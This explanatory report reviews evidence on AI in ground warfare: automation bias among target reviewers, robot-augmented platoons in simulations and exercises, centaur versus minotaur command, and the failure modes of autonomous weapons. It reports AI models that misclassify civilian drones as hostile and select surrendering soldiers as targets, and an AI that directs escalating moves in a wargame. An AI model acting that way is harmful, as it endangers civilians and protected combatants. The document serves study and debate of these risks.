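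Telling reviewers how reliable the machine is can also change their behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians hardly reacted. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding it couldn't improve accuracy in the experiment. In real use it could, if the uncertainty is stated honestly and applies to the particular target. Warnings also have to be hard to ignore. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, people went ahead despite the warnings. Software that won't release a target until somebody has added a recent image would be harder to bypass, though a commander could presumably order an exception.

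Giving supervisors independent evidence is the most promising way to help them catch the machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output for themselves. Simplistic explanations of the machine's reasoning can increase misplaced trust.

Asking people to make up their own minds before the machine gives its advice is not enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest such a period of deliberation, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them abandoned it. They needed something to check the robot's advice against, such as the image with its symbol still on it. A reviewer could check a building against a current photograph or an online map. For a man in a trench,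 live video from a second camera could let the reviewer see his raised hands instead of a box labelled "enemy".

The evidence for limiting the tempo comes mostly from individual cases. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first attack on Iran had shortened the time for finalising targets. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not explain the difference.

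A cap on approvals per hour would be simple to enforce, and the delay would do a ground force little harm when the target is a trench that will still be there in ten minutes. The cap would be useless against an incoming drone. The extra time also helps only if the reviewer has new evidence, and Central Command had few people left to supply it. According to NDTV, the Pentagon had cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one before the war, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school.

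## Do mixed units fight better than all-human or all-machine ones?

Infantry with robots probably fights better than the same infantry without them, as long as the robots and their radio links work. It is unclear whether it would also beat an all-machine force, because no published trial seems to have tested one against the other. Chess and laboratory experiments suggest that people add less to a team as the machine improves, but neither involves mud, jamming or enemy fire.

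### Forty soldiers against a company

The best-known comparison is a computer simulation that the US Army ran at Fort Benning, its infantry and armour centre in Georgia, in autumn 2019. It lasted a week, according to Inside Defense. Captain Philip Belanger commanded 40 simulated soldiers on foot, who had to dislodge about 120 defenders. Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that the Army would normally give this job to a battalion of more than 600. The software calculated whether each attack killed, wounded or missed each soldier, and it showed the players only what their own troops could have known.

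Ted Maciuba (2025), who managed robot requirements at Fort Benning, retold the experiment in *The 10x Tank Platoon*. The defenders had light armoured vehicles, and the platoon had no priority for mortars, artillery or air support. With ordinary equipment, the platoon failed repeatedly and suffered catastrophic casualties. The players then received dozens of drones and ground robots and won every battle, nearly a dozen in all. They lost robots but no soldiers, and the simulated soldiers never had to fire their weapons.

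The Army called the experiment "10X" because its chief of staff had asked for infantry ten times as lethal. The platoon's reach rose tenfold, from about 500 metres to 5,000, so the area it could reach rose a hundredfold, from under one square kilometre to more than 75. These figures measure reach, not how well the platoon fought, but Maciuba says that Army students at the Naval Postgraduate School later analysed the data and confirmed a tenfold gain in effectiveness.

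The students also used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes, to find out which machines mattered. They attributed the gain to the number of armed drones and loitering munitions. A 30-millimetre helicopter cannon mounted on a ground robot made no difference. This well-known win for ground robots therefore came mostly from the aircraft they carried and launched.

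The result also depended on technology that did not exist. The robots found their own way once a player had assigned them an area. A central AI was supposed to combine all the sensor data into one picture of the battle, but nobody had built it, so a neutral team of people read the data and texted Belanger summaries. The organisers assumed swarms of drones could launch and land by themselves. The defenders noticed the drones but couldn't shoot them down, and a real enemy would also try to jam the platoon's wireless network.

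The order of the battles favoured the robots too, because the earlier runs without them gave the players practice with the software. The players kept learning once the robots were added. In the players' first attack with robots, the drones flew ahead, found the defenders, and then had to wait for the slower ground vehicles that carried the firepower. By the second or third attempt, the players had coordinated everything into a single assault. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the change from catastrophe to no casualties, but the extra firepower might explain most of it. A fairer test would have given the ordinary platoon mortars or artillery of similar value.

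Belanger found the mixed platoon much more complex to lead than an ordinary one. He wondered whether a new lieutenant, the usual platoon leader, was right for the job. Maciuba is more enthusiastic, but he worked on the programme, and his article is speculative in places, suggesting for example that a future tank might use antigravity.

A year later, Fort Benning ran a larger, better-designed simulation. Eight soldiers from the 1st Cavalry Division and several from Fort Benning spent three weeks fighting dozens of mock battles, some with robotic combat vehicles and some without. The software counted each side's losses, and the organisers asked the soldiers whether two robots or four had worked better (Fisher, 2020, *To help develop robotic combat vehicle, experts at Fort Benning run futuristic computer simulation experiment*). The Army was still analysing the data at the time, and Fisher gives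 no results.

### RAND's robot tanks

The Fort Benning simulations tested whether robots help. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) at the think tank RAND examined how much it matters who controls the robots. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to represent a fight between an American and a Russian company, and played it twice. In the first game, the Americans had remote-controlled robotic combat vehicles. In the second, set in the 2030s, their vehicles chose and attacked targets by themselves. The Russians had conventional armoured vehicles both times.

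The remotely controlled vehicles had clear weaknesses compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, and the Russian side could easily exploit them. It could jam the remotely controlled vehicles. It could also effectively disable them by destroying the crewed vehicle from which the operators worked, as Keller (2021) points out in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are…*. If one crewed vehicle controls four robots, for example, destroying it takes five vehicles out of the fight.

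The players sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them explicitly as bait. This is an advantage over crewed vehicles, since few commanders would use a crew that way. But Keller asks what happens if the robots become too expensive to lose. Commanders may then start protecting them.

RAND's result is weak evidence that autonomous vehicles are better in combat. Each type of force fought only one game, so luck and the players' growing experience could have affected the outcome. The researchers also wrote the rules for how well each machine could see, shoot and resist jamming. In the journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note that the US Army did not envision vehicles with this much autonomy. The game does show fairly well how an enemy would attack a remotely controlled force, because that doesn't depend on the exact rules. RAND recommended such games mainly as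 a way for soldiers and engineers to work out what a machine needs to do.

### Exercises with real robots

In April 2026 an American infantry brigade used robots to break through a mined wire obstacle at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). A large carrier drone first brought up two small ones to simulate an attack on the enemy's jammers. Five waves of five drones followed, some to attack bunkers, vehicles and fighting positions, others to drop smoke. Two ground robots then placed 28-pound explosive charges to open gaps in the obstacle, and the infantry went in only after that.

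Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, said the machines "absolutely did what we asked". But he was judging his own exercise, and the account includes no comparison with an ordinary infantry attack on the same obstacle. Each drone also needed its own operator. When the brigade tried three drones per soldier elsewhere in the exercise, it "didn't work that well", Bell said, although later tests in Montana went better. The robots therefore freed few soldiers for other work, but moving soldiers away from the most dangerous place on the battlefield is still well worth doing.

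Bell also wanted sturdier ground robots because they got stuck in some terrain. The small drones cost about $750 each without extras, and his brigade might need 1,000 a week, far more than its soldiers can build. A mixed force that wins with enough drones may fight quite differently after a month of losses.

Exercises in which only one side has robots come closer to comparing mixed units with all-human ones. In one at Fort Polk, covered by Breaking Defense (2021), a battalion with experimental robots fought a brigade without them. In a multinational exercise, the opposing force mounted anti-tank missiles, smoke generators, tethered drones and electronic-warfare equipment on similar robots, according to Mobility Engineering's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise*. However, the Fort Polk battalion is the training centre's resident enemy and knows the ground far better than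 visiting units do, so a win for it would be weak evidence that the robots helped. The Army would learn more by having the same units fight again with the robots on the other side.

Other recent trials tested equipment and tactics rather than comparing kinds of force. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that several American divisions were trying out robots for first contact with the enemy. In May, American paratroopers in Morocco used ground robots in a practice counterattack. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Uses Ground Robots and Combat Vehicles* (2026) presented the robots as a way to reduce soldiers' exposure to fire.

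### What happened to centaur chess

Chess shows most clearly how a human-machine team changes as the machine improves, because millions of games exist and nobody disputes who won. Early results favoured the teams. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that he drew 3–3 with Topalov in 1998 when both had computers, a month after beating him 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two American amateurs with three PCs won against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machine could matter more than the strength of either partner.

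Human-machine teams no longer play chess better than programs alone. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast discussion with Sparrow, Scharre says that chess programs are now so good that "the human just gets in the way". He adds that Kasparov has moved to a "shepherd" model, in which a person picks the right program for the job but doesn't play alongside it. Humans contributed what the early programs did badly, such as long-term planning, and were no longer needed once the programs could do it well.

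Chess is a poor guide to the timetable for ground combat. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times under exactly the rules it will face later. Sparrow and Henschke accept that war is different, because existing simulations do not accurately represent weapons, units and terrain. Chess players also see the whole board, and terrain never obstructs their pieces.

Scharre says AI is effectively invincible at small-unit tactics in computer games such as StarCraft 2, because it can make each unit dodge enemy fire. Developers have to slow the programs down to make matches against people interesting. Real ground robots can't dodge like that, so an army would gain much less from the same software. Still, chess undermines the argument that mixed teams must win because humans and machines have different strengths. Those differences help a team only while the human is better than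 the machine at something that affects the result.

### When two heads are worse than one

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss.

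Two of the experiments show how this can go either way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Teams of people and AI generally gained when the people were better than the AI on their own, and lost when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. Creative tasks, such as writing text, were another possible exception. Teams gained 0.19 standard deviations on these and lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between given options. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

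For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, overruling the machine improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time he does it. Suppose software classifies 90 vehicles out of 100 correctly, a soldier classifies 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 vehicles, with the software right on 18 and the soldier right on eight. If he overrules the software every time they disagree, the team gets 80 right, compared with 90 for the software alone. If he overrules it on only eight, where he has seen something the camera missed, and is right on six of them, the team gets 94 right.

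For an army, these results suggest that people should be most useful where the software is poor. For example, Bloomberg reported that soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than Maven's software did. The meta-analysis also suggests that a staff officer drafting a plan may gain more from AI than a reviewer approving targets.

The meta-analysis is much weaker evidence about a platoon with robots. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. A centaur force depends on dividing the work, with the robot crossing the field while the soldier decides what to shoot. The experiments also generally didn't include an enemy trying to fool the AI. Software that outperforms people on clear images may do worse than they do once the enemy adds decoys, which would make the human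 partner valuable again.

Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. If a reviewer wrongly spares ten tanks and correctly spares five ambulances, he makes the team less accurate, but many people would still want to keep him.

### The minotaur argument

Sparrow and Henschke accept that people and machines will fight together but think Scharre has the roles the wrong way round. Their argument for minotaur teams, in which AI directs the people, has four steps:

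1. Thinking is easier to automate than physical work. Machines can already identify targets and set priorities, but they struggle to carry, load and climb.
2. Armies will therefore give machines the decisions and people the physical jobs, because that is the division that works.
3. People rarely contradict a machine that is usually right, so its advice gradually comes to have the force of orders.
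4. Minotaur teams decide faster and will beat centaur teams, so even reluctant armies will have to adopt them.

Sparrow and Henschke cite Amazon's warehouses as a civilian example of minotaurs, because software directs what workers fetch and where they find it. Lorry drivers increasingly follow routes from a logistics program, which may also penalise them for breaking its rules. For combat, Sparrow and Henschke imagine artillery crews who haul and load guns while a computer chooses the targets. They also describe a headset the US Army was developing that might one day display threats and suggested tactics to infantry.

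The third step is the most persuasive. If the headset combines data from drones, satellites and every other soldier's camera, a soldier who ignores its warning may get his friends killed. Sparrow and Henschke think it may even be wrong to go against such advice. They also suspect that some supposed centaurs, such as the C-RAM gun, are already minotaurs, because the gun's operator is unlikely to reject what the computer proposes. The experiments on automation bias partly support them, though the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice when they could check it.

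The step from warehouses to battle is weaker, because Amazon controls the layout of its buildings and nobody is trying to feed its software false orders. The fourth step has the same weakness as other arguments based on tempo, since a gun crew that spends an hour moving its gun gains little from receiving a target ten seconds earlier.

Sparrow and Henschke admit that their distinction is overstated, because how a team is classified depends on where one draws its boundary. An AI squad leader might have a human captain above it. An "autonomous" robot that returns to base for fuel and ammunition can equally be seen as the head of a minotaur, with its human mechanics as the body.

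### Scharre's replies

In the podcast, Scharre concedes that machines have turned out to be better at office work than at making a pot of coffee, and he thinks the minotaur is a real danger. His main reply is that armies can choose which tasks to give to machines. Some tasks, such as driving safely, should go to whoever does them best, but there may be others that people should keep even if machines would do them better. He regards decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession.

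Scharre also points out that countries can use the same technology in different ways, as China and the United States do with facial recognition. This is a poor comparison, because a country doesn't risk defeat by restricting facial recognition. Sparrow worries about an enemy who goes "all in for AI command" and wins. Scharre recognises this problem, and says that a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist.

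Scharre also replies that armies change slowly. AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, even though a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. Professional identity adds to the delay, as it did when navies moved from sail to steam and sailors didn't want to work in engine rooms. Scharre expects officers to welcome a machine that is fast and precise, but to hesitate over one that recommends a strange move whose value only becomes clear much later.

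Sparrow has some evidence of this reluctance too. When people said autonomous weapons would outperform humans, he used to ask whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few would. But he doubts an army that tried AI command could easily go back, because its human generals would lose their skills. He also finds it hard to imagine robots taking over infantry combat any time soon.

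### Who directs whom in Ukraine?

So far, Ukraine's use of ground robots mostly contradicts the minotaur prediction. People steer the robots, choose their targets and fire their weapons, while the robots go where it is dangerous. Sparrow and Henschke listed transporting ammunition among the jobs that require humans, but three years later Ukrainian robots were making tens of thousands of supply runs a month.

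They were right that such ground is hard for robots to cross alone, but they gave too little weight to remote control. An operator ten kilometres away can interpret the surroundings and make decisions for a robot that can't. An army can then replace a soldier at the front without needing an intelligent robot. This works only for some jobs, and people still load the robots, search cellars and hold captured trenches.

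Minotaurs, teams in which the machine directs the humans, are easier to find behind the front line. Sparrow and Henschke cite a 2022 report in *The Times* about "Uber-style" technology that helped Ukrainian forces destroy a Russian battalion. A gun crew that fires at whatever a program assigns fits their description much better than a robot's operator does. So does a targeting officer who approves Maven's suggestions one after another, even though he outranks most robot operators.

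Ukraine also gives some support to Scharre's claim that people can choose, since the commander of NC13 insists on a human decision before each attack. But the unit has given up little by doing so, because no enemy there has shown that its ground robots fight better when they choose their own targets. Scharre's observation that armies adopt robots slowly has less support. Ukraine's rapid adoption of ground robots suggests that peacetime budgets don't reliably predict what an army will do when its soldiers are dying.

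### Sent into danger by a machine

Sparrow and Henschke think there is a strong moral case for minotaur teams. If a machine makes fewer mistakes about who is friendly and finds threats sooner, soldiers under its direction are more likely to survive. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk, and an army fighting for a just cause has good reason to want to win.

One worry is that an AI commander might treat soldiers as cannon fodder, for example by using them to clear the way for a more valuable robot. The objection that the machine would waste lives is a doubt about how well it works, which a good record could answer. But some people would object even to a machine that lost fewer soldiers than any human general.

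Sparrow and Henschke give two philosophical versions of that objection. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat people merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people are unfree when they live under somebody's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because it can't take part in the exchange of reasons that would justify it. In a 2023 interview, Sparrow added that a machine can produce what looks like a reason but has no "skin in the game".

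They then note that human commanders also send people to their deaths, which is a difficulty for both versions. Soldiers agree to this when they enlist, and a general may have to sacrifice a platoon without explaining why. Consent is a better answer for volunteers than for conscripts, who never agreed to serve under anyone. Even volunteers who agreed to serve under human officers may not have agreed to serve under a machine. An army could ask recruits for that consent, but Sparrow wonders why anyone would join up to be "fodder for the machines".

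Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with giving machines this authority, because it seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people. It is hard to say how to weigh that feeling against lives saved. If an AI commander would lose 50 soldiers where a human would lose 80, refusing to use it means 30 more people die, and their families may not care much what the choice of commander expressed.

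Families may also want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a person further up the chain of command responsible, whatever philosophers conclude about the machine's responsibility. Henschke thinks that soldiers directed by AI and the people who put them in that position would need special training in the system's limits.

An army that wanted to avoid minotaurs could build better robots to take over the physical work. But the software that lets a robot cope with rubble and surprises might also make AI a better commander, so building these robots could speed up the shift to minotaurs. Countries could also try to ban minotaurs by treaty, though Sparrow and Henschke aren't sure this is feasible.

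They also think that anyone who objects to AI command should reconsider autonomous weapons. If it is wrong for a machine to send its own side's soldiers into danger, it is hard to explain why a machine may decide which enemy soldiers to kill. An army may owe its own troops more than it owes the enemy, which might justify exposing enemy soldiers to greater risk. But that doesn't explain why a machine's lack of respect or reasons would matter only for soldiers on its own side.

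## What goes wrong when machines fight without human supervision?

Ground robots that fight without supervision will sometimes attack people and vehicles they shouldn't, mostly because their software becomes much less accurate in conditions unlike its training data. They may also fail to recognize a surrender, and robots with identical software can all make the same mistake. Some analysts fear that opposing machines would escalate a fight before anyone could step in, but there is less evidence for this. Since there is no verified case of a ground robot choosing its own targets in Ukraine, most of the evidence comes from trials, wargames and argument.

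### Why land is harder than air or sea

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, notes that a machine hunting submarines in the deep sea is highly unlikely to meet a civilian vessel it could mistake for one, and that every ship has its own acoustic profile. Air combat also often takes place far from civilians.

A ground robot has to get around ditches, walls and fallen trees, and the same obstacles hide whatever is behind them. Civilians often stay in villages near the front. People's status can also change within seconds. A soldier who is firing may be unconscious a moment later, or may drop his rifle and raise his hands. From then on attacking him is prohibited, and software that classified him correctly ten seconds earlier may be wrong.

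### Driving well and judging well

Autonomous driving across rough country has improved a lot. DARPA started its RACER programme in 2021, and DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* explains that off-road driving had lagged behind road driving because the terrain is so complex and military vehicles have to cross it at useful speeds. RACER's software works without GPS or a map. It predicts the ground its sensors can't see, as a driver expects the road to continue over the brow of a hill, and drives more cautiously when the prediction is uncertain.

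The RACER programme began with off-road buggies and later added 12-ton tracked vehicles, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). In October 2025, army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, used one of the tracked vehicles with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise in California sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance. The programme's manager said robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports both trials as successes but gives no figures for how often a person had to intervene or how many vehicles got stuck.

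Field AI and Overland AI, two companies that grew out of the programme, are developing the technology further. Luber and Navas (2025), writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, were confident enough in autonomous driving to recommend that the Pentagon start no new purchases of ground vehicles that lack it.

The vehicles in these trials carried a mine-clearing charge or reconnaissance sensors, so the trials didn't test whether a robot can choose targets. Better driving could make poor judgement more dangerous, because a robot that can reach more villages will encounter more civilians.

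### How well software recognises targets

Software that recognises military vehicles very accurately in familiar surroundings can do very badly elsewhere. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested a neural network that names the type of vehicle in a radar image. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time in the places where it had trained and 22.8 per cent of the time in new ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

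The researchers then blanked out the vehicles and left only the ground around them. In the familiar places, the network still named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6 per cent of the time, so it could get most of its answers from the background. In the new places, this fell to 6.9 per cent. When the researchers kept the vehicles and removed the background, accuracy in the new places rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, which means the unfamiliar ground had caused some of the network's errors.

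A robot wouldn't necessarily attack the wrong vehicle three times out of four, because identifying the exact type of vehicle is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and ground robots mostly use cameras. More generally, a high test score is weak evidence of a weapon's accuracy unless the test took place somewhere new.

Some tests also use an easier task than a weapon would face. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available software on military images, but merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into one class called "vehicle". This makes sense for software trained on civilian pictures, but even a perfect score would not show that the software could tell a tank from a bus.

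General-purpose AI models, which can describe a scene in words, also make mistakes. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models directed a simulated defence against drones, and each confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified a civilian drone as hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", although guards, if anything, suggest a drone meant to fly near people. All three were small models from 2025, and larger ones may well do better.

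### Surprise, deception and shared faults

"Distributional shift" is the engineering term for conditions that differ from the training data. The best-known military example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that developed software to detect people approaching a squad. Scharre tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarised his account in 2023.

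A squad of eight US Marines walked around in front of a person detector for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. All eight succeeded, because the software had only learned to recognise people walking.

Scharre cautioned that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and software trained on more varied data would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine. But an enemy keeps looking for whatever the designers left out. The Marines found several gaps in a day, apparently without any technical knowledge of the detector. An enemy who captured a working robot could test disguises against it for weeks.

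When robots run the same software, a trick that fools one may fool the whole force. Suppose a disguise has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one robot. If ten robots made independent mistakes, the chance of fooling all of them would be one in ten billion. If they run the same software and see the disguised soldier from similar angles, the chance could be close to one in ten. Similarly, a fault that makes one robot attack a combine harvester it has mistaken for an armoured vehicle will probably affect every robot with that software.

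Soldiers share training and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent either, but soldiers vary more than copies of a program do. Armies also have good reasons to use one program widely. DARPA designed RACER's software to work on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and says retraining now takes a day instead of weeks. An army could therefore correct a fault across its fleet quickly once somebody noticed it, but if the robots were fighting out of contact, that might not happen until the surviving robots returned.

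### How a machine would recognise surrender

Sparrow separates two problems in recognising a surrender, the first of which is perception. The robot must see an enemy soldier and also work out from his movements, perhaps through smoke, that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands.

The second problem is recognizing that a soldier is trying to surrender. The signals vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A frightened conscript may wave a shirt. Sparrow argues that surrender involves three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so clear that missing it would be unreasonable. People have evolved to read such intentions, and he thought in 2015 that machines might not do so reliably for decades.

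*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that machines can recognise surrender. It points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so his enemies don't have to guess what he intends. The recognised gestures also leave him unable to fight. The paper claims that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands, and that some existing autonomous platforms already do.

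This is a good answer for a man standing in the open with his hands up, and computer vision has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote. But a man with a broken arm may not be able to raise his hands, and NDTV reported recent simulations in which AI models still selected surrendering soldiers as targets.

Simple rules for identifying enemies can fail when a soldier gives up his weapon. Sparrow suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

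If a robot spares anyone who raises his hands, soldiers can feign surrender whenever it approaches and start shooting again once it leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering, and that its software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It attacks one man who has surrendered and spares 49 who are still fighting. A commander who loses robots to those 49 will want the software set to accept fewer surrenders, but then the robots would kill more of the 20.

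Robots also can't easily take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to a machine might walk away afterwards, and may even be entitled to rejoin the war after a while if no human unit is near enough to capture them. Both sides could then start to treat every surrender to a robot as a trick.

Wounded soldiers may give no signal. A man lying still could be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim. A wound alone doesn't protect him, because he remains a target if he keeps fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that this is difficult to judge, and concludes that less is expected of a helicopter crew than of an infantryman in a trench, who can look closely and hear screams. That seems reasonable for a helicopter, but less so for a robot in the trench, which is as close as the infantryman and has the sensors its army chose to give it.

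Even establishing that somebody is unarmed can be hard. The article gives the hypothetical example of a drone that mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and so tends to kill cleaners and secretaries.

A person watching through a camera has a worse view than an infantryman but can still make sense of unusual behaviour. For example, an operator who knows that a man has just spent an hour under bombardment can guess why he is holding up a piece of cardboard. If unsure, the operator can wait to see whether the man follows the robot, which risks only the robot. In the Kharkiv region in 2025, human-controlled drones led prisoners to the Ukrainian lines.

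Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and sometimes don't bother to look for them. Sparrow therefore considered three standards for how well a machine should recognize surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The goal of reducing deaths would be enough to justify the first. He left the choice open, but doubted that robots would soon meet even the lowest standard.

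### Flash wars

Opposing machines can produce a bad result even if none of them malfunctions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another's sales. Scharre's *Army of None* discusses the danger of a similar spiral between weapons in a part called "Flash War".

If two groups of robots face each other and each is programmed to answer every shot with two, one stray shot brings a reply of two, then four, and the tenth reply is 1,024 shots. At one second per reply, this takes ten seconds. If an officer has to approve each reply and takes a minute to do it, it takes ten minutes, during which somebody will probably ask who fired first.

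The market analogy understates the danger of war in one way and overstates it in another. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the trades afterwards, but no authority can do the same for two armies. However, robots run out of ammunition and can only hit what is in range, so two groups of slow ground robots would probably destroy each other without starting a wider war. The risk of a wider war is greater if the robots' reports automatically trigger artillery or missiles.

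A human who doubts the information can slow or stop a response. *Army of None* retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Another officer might have believed the warning.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known game about machine escalation appears in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves later that year:

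1. The United States launched a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system.
2. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point to this, and it failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
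5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

Yuna Huh Wong, the lead researcher, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but that the first human deaths made it "a different game".

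The researchers concluded that escalation depended on whether people or machines made the decisions, and on which of them were at the front. The allies mostly had people making decisions and machines at the front. This is safer because people can intervene, and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. China had machines making many decisions and people at the front, which is the most dangerous combination. But the allies' caution left them reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

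The moves suggest that the inadvertent escalation came more from people misunderstanding what the machines were doing than from the speed of autonomous systems, which RAND reports as a cause. The one-ship blockade, for example, was baffling rather than fast. China may also have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was low-risk because nobody would die. The allies, who had people in charge, decided to sink the crewed submarine.

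This was one exploratory game about a naval crisis, and different players might have behaved differently. It provides little evidence about a firefight between ground robots. It is more useful as a warning that an army may attack robots more readily than people, and that the other side may not treat losing them as minor.

A later set of games gave less cause for concern. In early 2023 researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on their strategy. But people made the decisions, so the games tested whether fear of a rival's AI changes human behaviour, not what happens when machines shoot at each other. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks called for repeated, controlled wargames with AI players to replace anecdotes. That seems right, given how much discussion has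 relied on a single game.

### The case for letting machines fight alone

The best argument for full autonomy is that it works without communication. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that an American defence of Taiwan would need fully autonomous weapons, because jamming could make contact with them impossible. On land, an autonomous robot could guard a road without getting tired, even after losing its communication link.

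Autonomous weapons may also kill fewer civilians than the other weapons available. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill all of them and might harm workers next door. An autonomous drone that confuses brooms with rifles would kill three to five. The article argues that if those are the only options and attacking the building is justified, the commander has to use the drone.

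That conclusion is hard to avoid, but it depends on the commander knowing roughly how many mistakes the drone will make in that building. The radar experiment shows that an accuracy figure from one place can be badly wrong in another. The commander may also have other options, such as a remotely controlled drone, though its link might fail indoors.

### Limits on area, time and target

An army can reduce mistakes by limiting where, for how long and against what a machine may fight. A rough estimate of mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles is:

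civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × chance of mistaking each one for a target

Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a target. A robot confined to one square kilometre for one hour would attack a civilian vehicle about once in 200 missions. If it had ten square kilometres and ten hours, it would attack one about once in two missions. Limiting the area and time helps even if the assumed error rate is wrong, because the robot can meet fewer vehicles.

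*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older automatic defences caused less concern. They shoot at simple targets such as incoming shells, and the user is on the spot and can switch them off if circumstances change. A mobile robot with complex target recognition has neither advantage.

Time limits also matter for surrender. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which soon hit one of a few targets that a person is watching at launch, from those on a "long leash", which roam and find their own targets. He compares a tight-leash weapon to a torpedo that may travel for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders on the way, its destruction is a tragedy, but whoever fired did nothing wrong. When a long-leash weapon attacks, nobody has checked whether that target has surrendered.

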